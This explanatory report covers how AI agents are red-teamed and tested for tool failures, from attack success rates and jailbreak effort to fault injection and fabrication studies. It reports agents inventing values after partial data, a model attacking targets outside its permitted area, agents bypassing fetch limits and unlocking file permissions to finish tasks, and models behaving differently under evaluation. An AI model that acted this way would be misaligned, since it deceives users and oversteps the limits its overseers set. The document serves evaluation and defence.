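Testers often summarise their results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two such rates. They start by defining what the rate is an estimate of. Their version of a threat model has three components, M = (s, D, C):

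- s, the success criteria, equals 1 if a response is the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it is not;
- D is a distribution of goals, which specifies how likely each goal is to come up;
- C stands for the conditions, including the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

Together, these components define a probability α, the chance that an attack succeeds according to s, under the conditions C, when its goal comes from D. Nobody can observe α directly. Testers pick n goals, attack the system, let a judge J mark each result as 1 or 0, and calculate

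ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ J(resultᵢ).

This average estimates α in the way that a survey of 1,000 voters estimates the opinion of a country.

Changing any of the components changes α, even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose attackers succeed in 30% of the tests where they seek unauthorised money and 2% of the tests where they seek another customer's details. If 80% of the tests pursue money and 20% pursue details, the overall rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%. With the proportions reversed, it is 7.6%. The shop has no random sample of attackers from which to estimate the true mix, so it must partly choose D itself. It should publish the rate for each goal alongside any average.

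Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first is *conceptual coherence*: the two underlying probabilities must be comparable. In their medical analogy, 65% of patients survive two years on a new treatment and 40% survive three years on the old one. Nobody should conclude from this that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

They found a similar mistake in a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The first method had a success rate of 89% and the second 31%. For the first method, the original researchers had collected 392 responses per goal and judged the most promising one. For the second, they had collected and judged only one response per goal. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two figures therefore don't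 show which method is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a study that compared 17 attack methods, using about 50 attempts per goal for each method. As a baseline, the study tried the plain requests once each, without any attack. On one version of Llama 2, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature setting, the success rate rose to 83%. The two studies used different judges, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

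The second requirement, *measurement validity*, is that each rate must measure the probability it is supposed to measure. The same study of 17 methods used 160 requests meant to break AI companies' rules. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can explain without breaking any reasonable reading of those rules. Among the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions. The study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models, but many of those successes may have been acceptable answers. The refund assistant's testers would make the same error if they counted a $60 refund for a cracked lamp on day 11 as a successful attack.

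Judges can also distort a comparison. In one of the researchers' calculations, a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems with a true rate of 50%, yet their rates appear to be 60% and 46%.

These requirements apply to rates, but not all adversarial testing has to produce a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers may only want to prove that a failure is possible. If one tester gets a $400 refund for a $60 lamp, the shop should fix the refund tool without waiting for a valid estimate of α.

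### One attempt or the best of many

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 2% chance per attempt, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Both percentages correctly describe the same assistant, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

The shop's threat model allows 50 attempts per goal, so 64% is the more relevant figure. The shop can also use the formula to compare repairs. If better instructions halve the chance per attempt to 1%, the attacker still succeeds within 50 attempts about 40% of the time. If the shop locks an account after five refused claims, an attacker with a single account succeeds only about 10% of the time. But the attacker in the threat model has ten accounts, so the lock achieves little unless the shop can recognise that they belong to the same person.

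Real attempts are rarely independent. If attacks always work for 2% of goals and never work for the rest, the average success rate per attempt is 2%, but after 50 attempts on each goal the attacker has still reached only 2% of the goals. As long as the attacker learns nothing between attempts, an average rate of 2% per attempt can lead to anything from 2% to 64% success over 50 attempts, depending on how unevenly the weaknesses are spread across goals. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

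Published results for AI models fall between the extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on this 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

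In a newer example, from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios to get the model to follow instructions planted in material it read. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 9.26% chance of success, any given scenario would have had less than a one in 200 million chance of withstanding all 200 attempts, yet nine did. A developer who saw only the 9.26% would not know that a persistent attacker could almost always succeed in some scenarios but failed in others. Adding software that checks incoming material for planted instructions reduced the figures to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios.

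Anthropic describes the assumptions behind this test as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. The shop could include the risk of detection in its own threat model by ending a tester's turn whenever its fraud monitoring would have raised an alarm.

### Opponents who adapt

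A fixed set of known attacks takes few resources to run and gives every model the same test. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) examined 12 recent defences, and opponents who adapted their attacks to each one got past them all. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

The formal account helps to explain why. An attacker who chose every message before seeing the defence works under different conditions C from one who can study the defence and respond to it, so the two tests estimate different probabilities. Developers may also have tuned a defence until the known attacks stopped working. A low score on those attacks then confirms that the tuning worked, but gives little evidence of how the defence would handle attacks that nobody has tried yet.

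Fixed sets of attacks can also favor new models over old ones. Gray Swan, together with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers, created a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to public competitions and that worked well across several models. Models that had been targets in the competitions tend to do worse on it, because contestants had often tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that contestants had not tailored any of the attacks to Fable 5.1.

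Only 0.1% of the benchmark attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, and 1.0% with fifteen. The automated attacker in the coding scenarios succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but the tests used different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Also, when a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as potentially dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding scenarios, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate is therefore useful for judging the product's safety in such tasks, but it hardly measures Fable 5.1's own resistance.

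Fixed test sets are still useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old weakness, and for comparing versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But a buyer cannot tell from this result how long a skilled opponent would need to find a jailbreak outside the collection.

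### Current practice at developers and government institutes

Large developers now attack their own models with automated opponents, then pay outside companies to attack them too. In Anthropic's internal test, a language model plays a human attacker who wants help with offensive hacking. It can send the safeguarded model up to 400 requests, is told when a safeguard blocks one, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal that a program can check. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

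Anthropic also classifies the jailbreaks that testers find according to how much each adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By this standard, Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about its next model in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

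AISI, a UK government body that tests advanced models, has more access than an ordinary attacker. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without certain protections, and internal policy guidance. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately. Anthropic gave researchers from the UK and US governments access to its models at several stages of development, according to CyberScoop. Such access saves testers time and helps them find the weak layer, much as round 2 would for the refund assistant. But if testers find a weakness with three protections switched off, an attacker would still have to get past those protections to exploit it in the product.

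AISI often measures the effort an attack requires. In December 2025, the UK government announced that the time its testers took to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system AISI had tested still had some weakness. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

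The research organisation FAR.AI applied a similar idea in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much money an attacker would need to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking.

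| Testers | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trajectory Labs** | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity safeguards | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| **10a Labs** | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity safeguards | Over 6,700 automated and manual requests | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| **Gray Swan** | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity safeguards | An automated attacker with 200 questions to get answered | Useful information for two questions, neither from the clearly harmful half |
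| **AISI** | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in May 2026 | About six hours | Hacking tips |
| **FAR.AI** | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 for each model | Reliable jailbreaks |

The table's figures of 74 hours for Fable 5.1 and six hours for ChatGPT aren't directly comparable, because the testers had different goals, access and definitions of success, and a hacking tip is much less than a working exploit. FAR.AI's comparison between models is more informative, since all four faced the same conditions. Cost is also convenient for the shop, which can compare it directly with the $2,000 that its imagined thief could collect.

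### What adversarial tests miss

Opponents look for failures that they can cause, so they may overlook those that happen without them. A tester playing a thief might never try the harmless messages of the couple who write from two phones at once and want only one refund. An agent can also do damage on its own initiative. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, when asked to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, attacked targets outside the permitted area in some simulated runs, although nobody was trying to trick it. It did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such actions, to see what the model would attempt without them. A test that counted only successful attacks by a malicious user would not have recorded this behaviour.

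Harms outside the stated goals can go unnoticed even when they occur during the test. The refund assistant's testers try to obtain money, private details and false e-mails. If the assistant is slower to believe customers who write in imperfect English, no attacker gains anything, so the testers record no success. Testers who read the full logs may still find unexpected behavior. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, one partner saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.

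A low attack success rate can also hide harm to honest users. An assistant that refuses every refund, for example, has a rate of zero for unauthorised payments. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously. It acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Two months later, the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If a filter wrongly stopped even 1% of the shop's 100,000 chats a year, it would inconvenience 1,000 honest customers.

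This often happens because attackers and honest users ask for the same thing. Anthropic's example is security professionals who break into a system with its owner's permission. Their requests differ from a criminal's only in who is asking and with what authority, so Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block both until Anthropic had better ways to identify trustworthy users. Testers should therefore run legitimate requests alongside the attacks and report both results. In one of Anthropic's tests, run without the extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and helped with 98.4% of legitimate ones, while Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. A shop that worried more about losing customers than about fraud might prefer the second pattern.

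Attackers in the threat model cannot interrupt the payment provider's reply, so tests limited to those attackers won't show what happens after a tool breaks. An attacker might still benefit from such a fault without causing it.

Adversarial testing also can't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. An attack success rate doesn't predict how many thefts will occur, just as the 12 double refunds in 5,000 automated requests were not a failure rate for ordinary use.

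### Whether red teaming is for show

Some critics regard red teaming, the common name for adversarial testing, as a performance that lets companies release risky products. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* presents opposing views on whether the company's approach to launching Fable 5 is a responsible standard or a "commercially driven illusion of safety". Supporters pointed to more than 1,000 hours of outside testing and rewards for reported flaws, which had found no universal jailbreak. Critics replied that filters only delay attackers, and that no red-teaming programme has reliably predicted what real attackers will do.

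The critics soon had an example to cite. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique for Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter on 1 July, about three weeks after the launch. The earlier statement, "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours", may still have been accurate, because the technique may have been narrower than a universal jailbreak. But it did not rule out a serious jailbreak, and one emerged within a month. The new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, which is again a result for one known attack.

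Companies also usually choose their outside testers, agree the goals with them and select what to publish. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI described over 5,000 hours of red teaming by more than 400 outside testers for GPT-5. Those figures measure effort, about 12 hours per person, but not what the testers found. For the later GPT-5.2, OpenAI published benchmark results on planted instructions but not how the attacks' success rate changed with repeated attempts.

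The best reply to the charge that this testing is pure performance is that testers find weaknesses and developers then repair them. AISI reports that its tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities and led to concrete changes. The 40-fold increase in the time its testers needed is further evidence that safeguards have improved, particularly as the testers presumably became more skilled over that time. AISI also publishes results that companies would probably not choose to publicize, such as those on GPT-6 Astra.

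Red teaming is therefore worth doing, but the critics are right to distrust an announcement that it took place. The announcement is more credible if the company states the threat model and the budget, reports both successful and failed attacks, and lets outsiders repeat the test after the repairs. It also matters whether a bad result could have delayed the release. If the launch date was fixed regardless of the findings, the testing could still improve the product, but it could not prevent a premature release.

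The objection that safeguards only delay attackers is stronger for some attacks than for others. An attack that takes 100 hours to develop and earns $2,000 pays $20 an hour, so most thieves will look for an easier target. But if a single success could help someone build a biological weapon, a determined group might spend months trying, and a delay is useful mainly if the developer detects the attempts and responds before they succeed.

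## Recovery testing of the model's response to failed tools

Customers, honest or not, cannot make the shop's order look-up time out or return last week's record, so testers have to cause these failures to see how the refund assistant responds. Engineers call this *fault injection*. The testers place a small program between the assistant and its tools, and the program lets most calls through but blocks one or changes the response.

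Ordinary software handles such faults as a programmer specified in advance, for example by waiting two seconds and trying again. A language model instead receives the error message or damaged record as more text and generates a response that fits it. It might repeat the call, use another tool, explain the problem to the customer, or describe an order it never received.

### Choosing a fault for the order look-up

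Testers have to decide which tool call to put a fault in. *ReliabilityBench* chooses at random, and at its medium setting each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault. If a refund takes four calls, about 54% of conversations (1 − 0.825⁴) contain at least one fault. This suits a shop that wants to know how the assistant handles unreliable software in general. To study one particular fault, it is quicker to choose the call and the fault in advance. Only 15% of the random faults are stale data, so the order look-up would return an outdated record in about 2.6% of conversations, and testers would need 38 conversations on average to see one.

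The same fault can also cause different harm depending on when it occurs. If the order look-up fails before the refund, the assistant may pay the wrong amount. If a second look-up fails after the refund, the assistant may tell the customer that no refund exists.

For the look-up, the shop might plan these faults:

| Fault | What the assistant receives | Does a retry help? | Clue that something is wrong | Correct response |
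|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timeout** | An error after 30 seconds | Often | The error message | Retry once or twice, then pass the claim to staff |
| **Refusal** | "Access denied" | No | The error message | Stop and pass the claim to staff |
| **Malformed data** | A record with random symbols instead of the price | Sometimes | The unreadable price | Retry once, then treat the price as unknown |
| **Partial data** | A record without its list of earlier refunds | Rarely | The missing list | Retry once, then pass the claim to staff |
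| **Stale data** | Yesterday's copy, without this morning's refund | Rarely | The date of the copy, if the tool includes it | Pass the claim to staff |
| **False success** | The status "success" with the record of another order | Rarely | The order number in the record | Reject the record and pass the claim to staff |

The third column affects the results more than testers might expect. An assistant that blindly repeats calls gets full marks if every injected fault disappears at the second attempt, while a sensible retry looks like wasted time if no fault ever disappears. Real outages can clear quickly or persist, so the shop should test both.

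Testers should also decide whether the assistant has another way to get the information. A customer could paste the order confirmation into the chat, but it could be forged, so the only safe alternative to the look-up is to refer the customer to a member of staff. A test that counts only completed refunds as successes would fail an assistant that correctly did this.

Finally, each test needs a fault-free run for comparison. Suppose the assistant handles 60% of claims correctly when the look-up times out. The timeouts have little effect if it handles 62% correctly without them, but a large effect if it handles 95% correctly.

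*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a testing tool that compares an agent's runs with and without a single fault. It records every tool response in a fault-free run, then replays the run with exactly one response changed. If the agent then makes calls that it did not make the first time, those calls reach the real tools. A shop should therefore connect the testing tool to a test copy of its systems, or its assistant might issue real refunds. After a repair, developers can inject the same fault again and check whether the failure is gone. The replay removes differences in the data, but the model's output can still vary from run to run, so testers should repeat both versions.

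### Fabricated answers after partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses targeted faults to study four agents. It introduces a test environment, RetryRealistic, with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and a second way to reach it if one tool fails. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven across tasks.

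The researchers injected nine types of fault. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six persisted: denied permission, a missing login, a missing resource, malformed output, partial data, and a command that ended with an error. The researchers ran every suitable combination of task and fault three times with each agent, for a total of 2,100 runs with faults.

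They sorted the final answers into three groups. One was *honest failure*, where the agent reported that it could not get the result or gave no result. Another was *fabrication*, where it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

| Agent's model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4** | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
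| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| **All four** | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A shop that compared only their recovery rates would consider them nearly equal, but customer service staff can handle "I can't find your order" much more easily than a confident wrong answer.

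None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so these rates may be too high for newer ones. "Fabrication" is a broad label that would include a simple arithmetic mistake. The researchers also ran every task without a fault but report results only for the runs with faults, so some of the wrong answers might have occurred without the fault.

The type of fault made a large difference. Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault, and did so for every agent. In one case, an agent received only half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the system denied permission, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but by their own calculation the fault explains only about 6% of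 the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%, so neither is much help in predicting a single run.

Kaynar and colleagues found a pattern they call *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them and builds its answer on them, rather than inventing an answer after several failed attempts as it runs out of steps. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

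The researchers also report that agents which repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because partial data produce no visible failure, so nearly all of those runs fall in the group with few retries and raise its fabrication rate.

A further experiment gives better support. The researchers disturbed the same tool call each time and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, in about 20% after a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% after an explicit message that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs after partial data and in none after the explicit message. The smallest model's rates were closer, at 37% and 33%, so it often fabricated even without misleading data.

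The refund assistant would have this problem if the order look-up returned a record that omitted earlier refunds. The rest of the record would look normal and the claim would fit the policy, so the assistant would refund the same lamp again.

### Instructions, retries and monitors

The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and correct answers hardly changed. But when tools returned only partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 40%. The instruction cannot help an agent that has not detected that data is missing. Letting the model write out its reasoning before it acts helps more. Without that step, fabrication rose to 25.6% overall and to 52% after partial data.

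The researchers also added a monitor, which combines a second, stronger model with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the model reviews each step and can advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor makes up to four checks:

1. Code looks for the main values in the answer among the tool outputs, and objects if none of them appears there.
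2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation. It does this before any objection under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. In the remaining cases, the model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

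The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An earlier version, which only asked the model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Reviewing the steps took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer correct answers with the monitor than without it. When tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. Its final checks could not catch the $32,000 total either, because that sum is correct for the rows the agent received.

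Mazumder and Lia found a similar divide between visible and invisible faults. They tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and the configurations passed between 77 and 105 scenarios. On average, they passed at least 8.6 out of 10 scenarios for each fault that involved an error or a changed data format. For stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results, the averages were between 4.2 and 5.2. For example, when a user asked for India's current population, three of the five configurations presented a 2011 census figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

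The researchers then gave the weakest agent an automatic retry. With it, the agent passed 10 out of 10 timeout scenarios, up from 3, while its passes on stale data fell from 4 to 3. Its passes on denied permission also rose from 3 to 10, but a shop should not expect that gain in practice. AgentCheck changes only one response, so the repeated call probably got the normal answer, whereas a real refusal would usually persist.

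For the refund assistant, the best protection against partial data is probably a check in the look-up tool. If every record includes the number of items and refunds it should contain and when it was copied, a few lines of code can reject an incomplete or outdated one. The assistant would then receive an error message instead of a faulty record that looks plausible. It might still fabricate an answer, but the experiments suggest it would do so less often.

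### Larger models and realistic faults

Buying a larger model may seem simpler than changing the tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested this with two open models from one family, gpt-oss, which have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.)

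To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects that offer such tools. About 71% of the usable failure reports involved explicit errors, and about 91% involved faults that lasted until someone fixed them. The researchers then injected faults in these proportions while the agents worked on 25 tasks, using three software frameworks.

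The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%). But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or disadvantage from size. The researchers also compared only two models, so their result is weak evidence about others.

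In RetryRealistic, Llama 3.1 70B gave more correct answers than the 8B version and fabricated less. This does not contradict the gpt-oss result, because Iannillo and colleagues compared each model with its own fault-free performance, whereas the larger Llama may have been better at the tasks even without faults. A shop that wants fewer wrong refunds can compare models by their final error rates, but it needs the fault-free comparison to judge whether a larger model is worth its price as protection against outages.

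The drop in the score also doesn't necessarily show a lack of skill. If a tool fails permanently and no other source has the data, the best possible answer is that the data are unavailable, which does not complete the task. Yet an agent that converted units from memory, without using the tool, scored 9.3 out of 10 for task completion. Memory may be good enough for converting units, but a refund assistant that gave the price of a lamp from memory would be guessing.

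### Whether the agent could have known

When the reply to a refund payment is lost, the order record shows no refund for the lamp, and none of the assistant's four tools can show it the provider's accounts. If the assistant then issues a second refund, a better model would not have helped, because the assistant could not have found out about the first. The second refund would be the model's mistake if the first were noted further down in the record.

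*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this distinction in simulated retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. It records the step T_E at which the agent has seen enough evidence to contradict the false fact, and the step T_S at which the agent first uses that fact in a message or tool call. If T_E comes before T_S, the agent had the evidence in time to avoid using the false fact. Otherwise the evidence arrived too late to prevent the first use or, in some runs, never arrived.

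The researchers included a fault only if the agent could have discovered it in time using permitted calls. They tested each agent only on tasks it had already solved without a fault. They ran 1,191 faulted conversations with five models and used the first run of each combination for their main results.

In one of the four faults, a tool reported that it had changed a flight reservation when it had not. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. Agents treated the false report as true in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101 runs, they never saw the unchanged reservation. In the other 44, they saw it, but in only 17 of them before first relying on the false report, and in 27 afterwards.

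Only 17 runs can support the claim that agents ignore evidence in front of them. The agents were still at fault in the other 84, since they could have read the reservation again with one extra call and did not do so in time. They failed to check the evidence rather than failing to believe it, which needs a different fix.

A small cue to check can help. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation again, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and accepted the false report in all 115, up from 76. Models also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna read the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30. For the refund assistant, the harness could look up the order after every payment and add the result to the conversation, so the check does not depend on the model.

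Models can also use wrong data when the tool's response contains enough evidence to show the error. In another fault, the reservation tool gave a return date earlier than the date of the outbound flight in the same response. All five models used the impossible date, in all 149 runs.

He and colleagues also distinguish three things that testers often call recovery. *Prevention* means the agent never relies on the false fact, *revision* means it relies on the fact but later changes its position, and *repair* means someone undoes the effects. The agent no longer maintained the false claim at the end of 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence about the reservation came late, but it still did in 14 of the 17 where the evidence came early. A refund assistant that corrects itself may leave the customer better informed, but the correction does not return a wrong payment, and repairing the shop's records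 requires separate tests.

### When a refusal is a limit

A customer asks for a refund on a lamp that a partner ordered from a different account. The look-up returns the error "This order belongs to another account." The assistant could try the partner's name, search for other orders to the same address, or ask the customer for the partner's e-mail address and start again as the partner. If one of these worked and the customer got the correct $60, a test that checks only the final refund would record a successful recovery, even though the assistant had bypassed a rule that protects customers' privacy.

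Agents have done similar things outside fault-injection tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

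Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world effects and considers the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

The link-shortening case shows that misconduct can closely resemble good recovery. When a call failed, the agent found another route and continued with its task, which is what many recovery tests reward. But the fetch tool's limit may have been there for a reason, and nothing in the task gave the agent permission to bypass it.

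RetryRealistic has the same ambiguity. In the main experiment, the researchers prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it in an additional experiment, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The score counts an agent that unlocks a file for itself as having recovered. The same behaviour would fail under AgentCheck's rule for denied permission, which requires the agent to report the refusal and forbids it from looking for a workaround.

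The right response to a refusal depends on the reason for it. An installer may have locked a file by mistake, in which case its owner would be glad if the agent unlocked it, or someone may have locked it to keep the agent out. The error message can be identical in both cases. When the agent cannot tell which applies, it should ask, since an unnecessary question takes a minute and an unauthorised workaround may be impossible to undo.

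Before the test, testers should decide what each tool refusal means and put the necessary information where the assistant can see it. For example, the assistant may retry after "the order service is restarting" but not after "this order belongs to another account". Testers can then score separately whether the customer got the right outcome and whether any tool call went beyond what the assistant was allowed to do. They can get the second score from the log of tool calls. For the first, handing the claim to staff should count as a right outcome after a genuine refusal.

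Suppose 20 of 100 tests contain such a refusal. One assistant stops at all 20 and completes the other 80 refunds, while another bypasses every refusal and completes all 100. A score based on completed refunds ranks the second assistant higher, so a developer who trained or selected models by that score would favour the wrong behaviour. As in adversarial tests, an assistant that always gives up should not score well either.

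Test results may not match what agents do in service. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An agent that mistakes a refusal for a test of persistence may try harder to get round it than it would with a real customer. The shop's tests could also be too optimistic, since an agent that guesses their purpose correctly could behave better than usual.

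### What tests with failed tools miss

Testers learn nothing about faults that they do not inject. Iannillo and colleagues carefully matched their mix of faults to real failure reports, but their tool cannot cut data short, the fault that caused the most fabrication in RetryRealistic. Public reports also contain few brief faults, perhaps because people have little reason to report a problem that disappears by itself. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that the researchers' tool injected were short-lived or intermittent. The shop's failure-mode analysis and incident logs can help to fill such gaps.

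Some planned faults never take effect. In 118 of RetryRealistic's 2,100 runs, the agent did not make the call that would have triggered the fault. The partial-data fault fired in 307 of the 324 runs meant to have it, but it changed nothing in 84 of those 307, for example because the response had only one row. That leaves 223 runs with partial data. If all the fabrications occurred in those 223, the true fabrication rate after partial data would be 56% instead of 38%. In the study of protocol faults, 12.2% of runs had no fault, and leaving them out increases the drop in the score from 60% to 67%. Testers should log whether each fault took effect, because otherwise they may credit an assistant with handling a fault that had no effect.

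Faults also occur together, but AgentCheck injects only one at a time. If each of four calls can suffer any of six faults, there are 24 single faults but 216 pairs on different calls, so the shop can start with pairs that share a cause. For example, an overloaded order database might time out on one call and return an old copy on the next, so an assistant that sensibly retried would receive a stale record. A test with one conversation also cannot show how many conversations affect each other. If the look-up fails for everyone and each assistant repeats the call three times, the database receives four times its usual number of requests when it can least handle them.

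Slow corruption is harder to catch because no single call fails. Suppose a nightly job damages one order record in 1,000, chosen at random. Within 30 days of purchase, about 3% of orders would have a wrong price, date or list of refunds. The assistant would treat each damaged record as normal, and the shop would discover the problem only by comparing its records with another source, such as the payment provider's accounts. RetryRealistic, like most such tests, creates fresh files and databases for every run, so this damage would never accumulate in it.

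## Recovery testing of records after an interrupted action

Suppose a shop's AI assistant requests a $60 refund for a customer and the payment system's reply gets lost. If the assistant tries again, the customer may receive $120. If it assumes that the payment went through, the customer may receive nothing. If it stops, nobody knows whether the shop still owes the money. An assistant that reports the problem instead of inventing a result has behaved well, but someone still has to check whether the refund was paid.

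No fixed rule handles every timed-out refund correctly. Suppose 1,000 refunds of $60 time out in a year, but the provider had already paid 600 of them. A shop that always retries pays those 600 customers twice and loses $36,000. If it always assumes success instead, the other 400 customers go unpaid.

### Where a crash can fall

A crash or a lost message can interrupt the refund at five points in its timeline:

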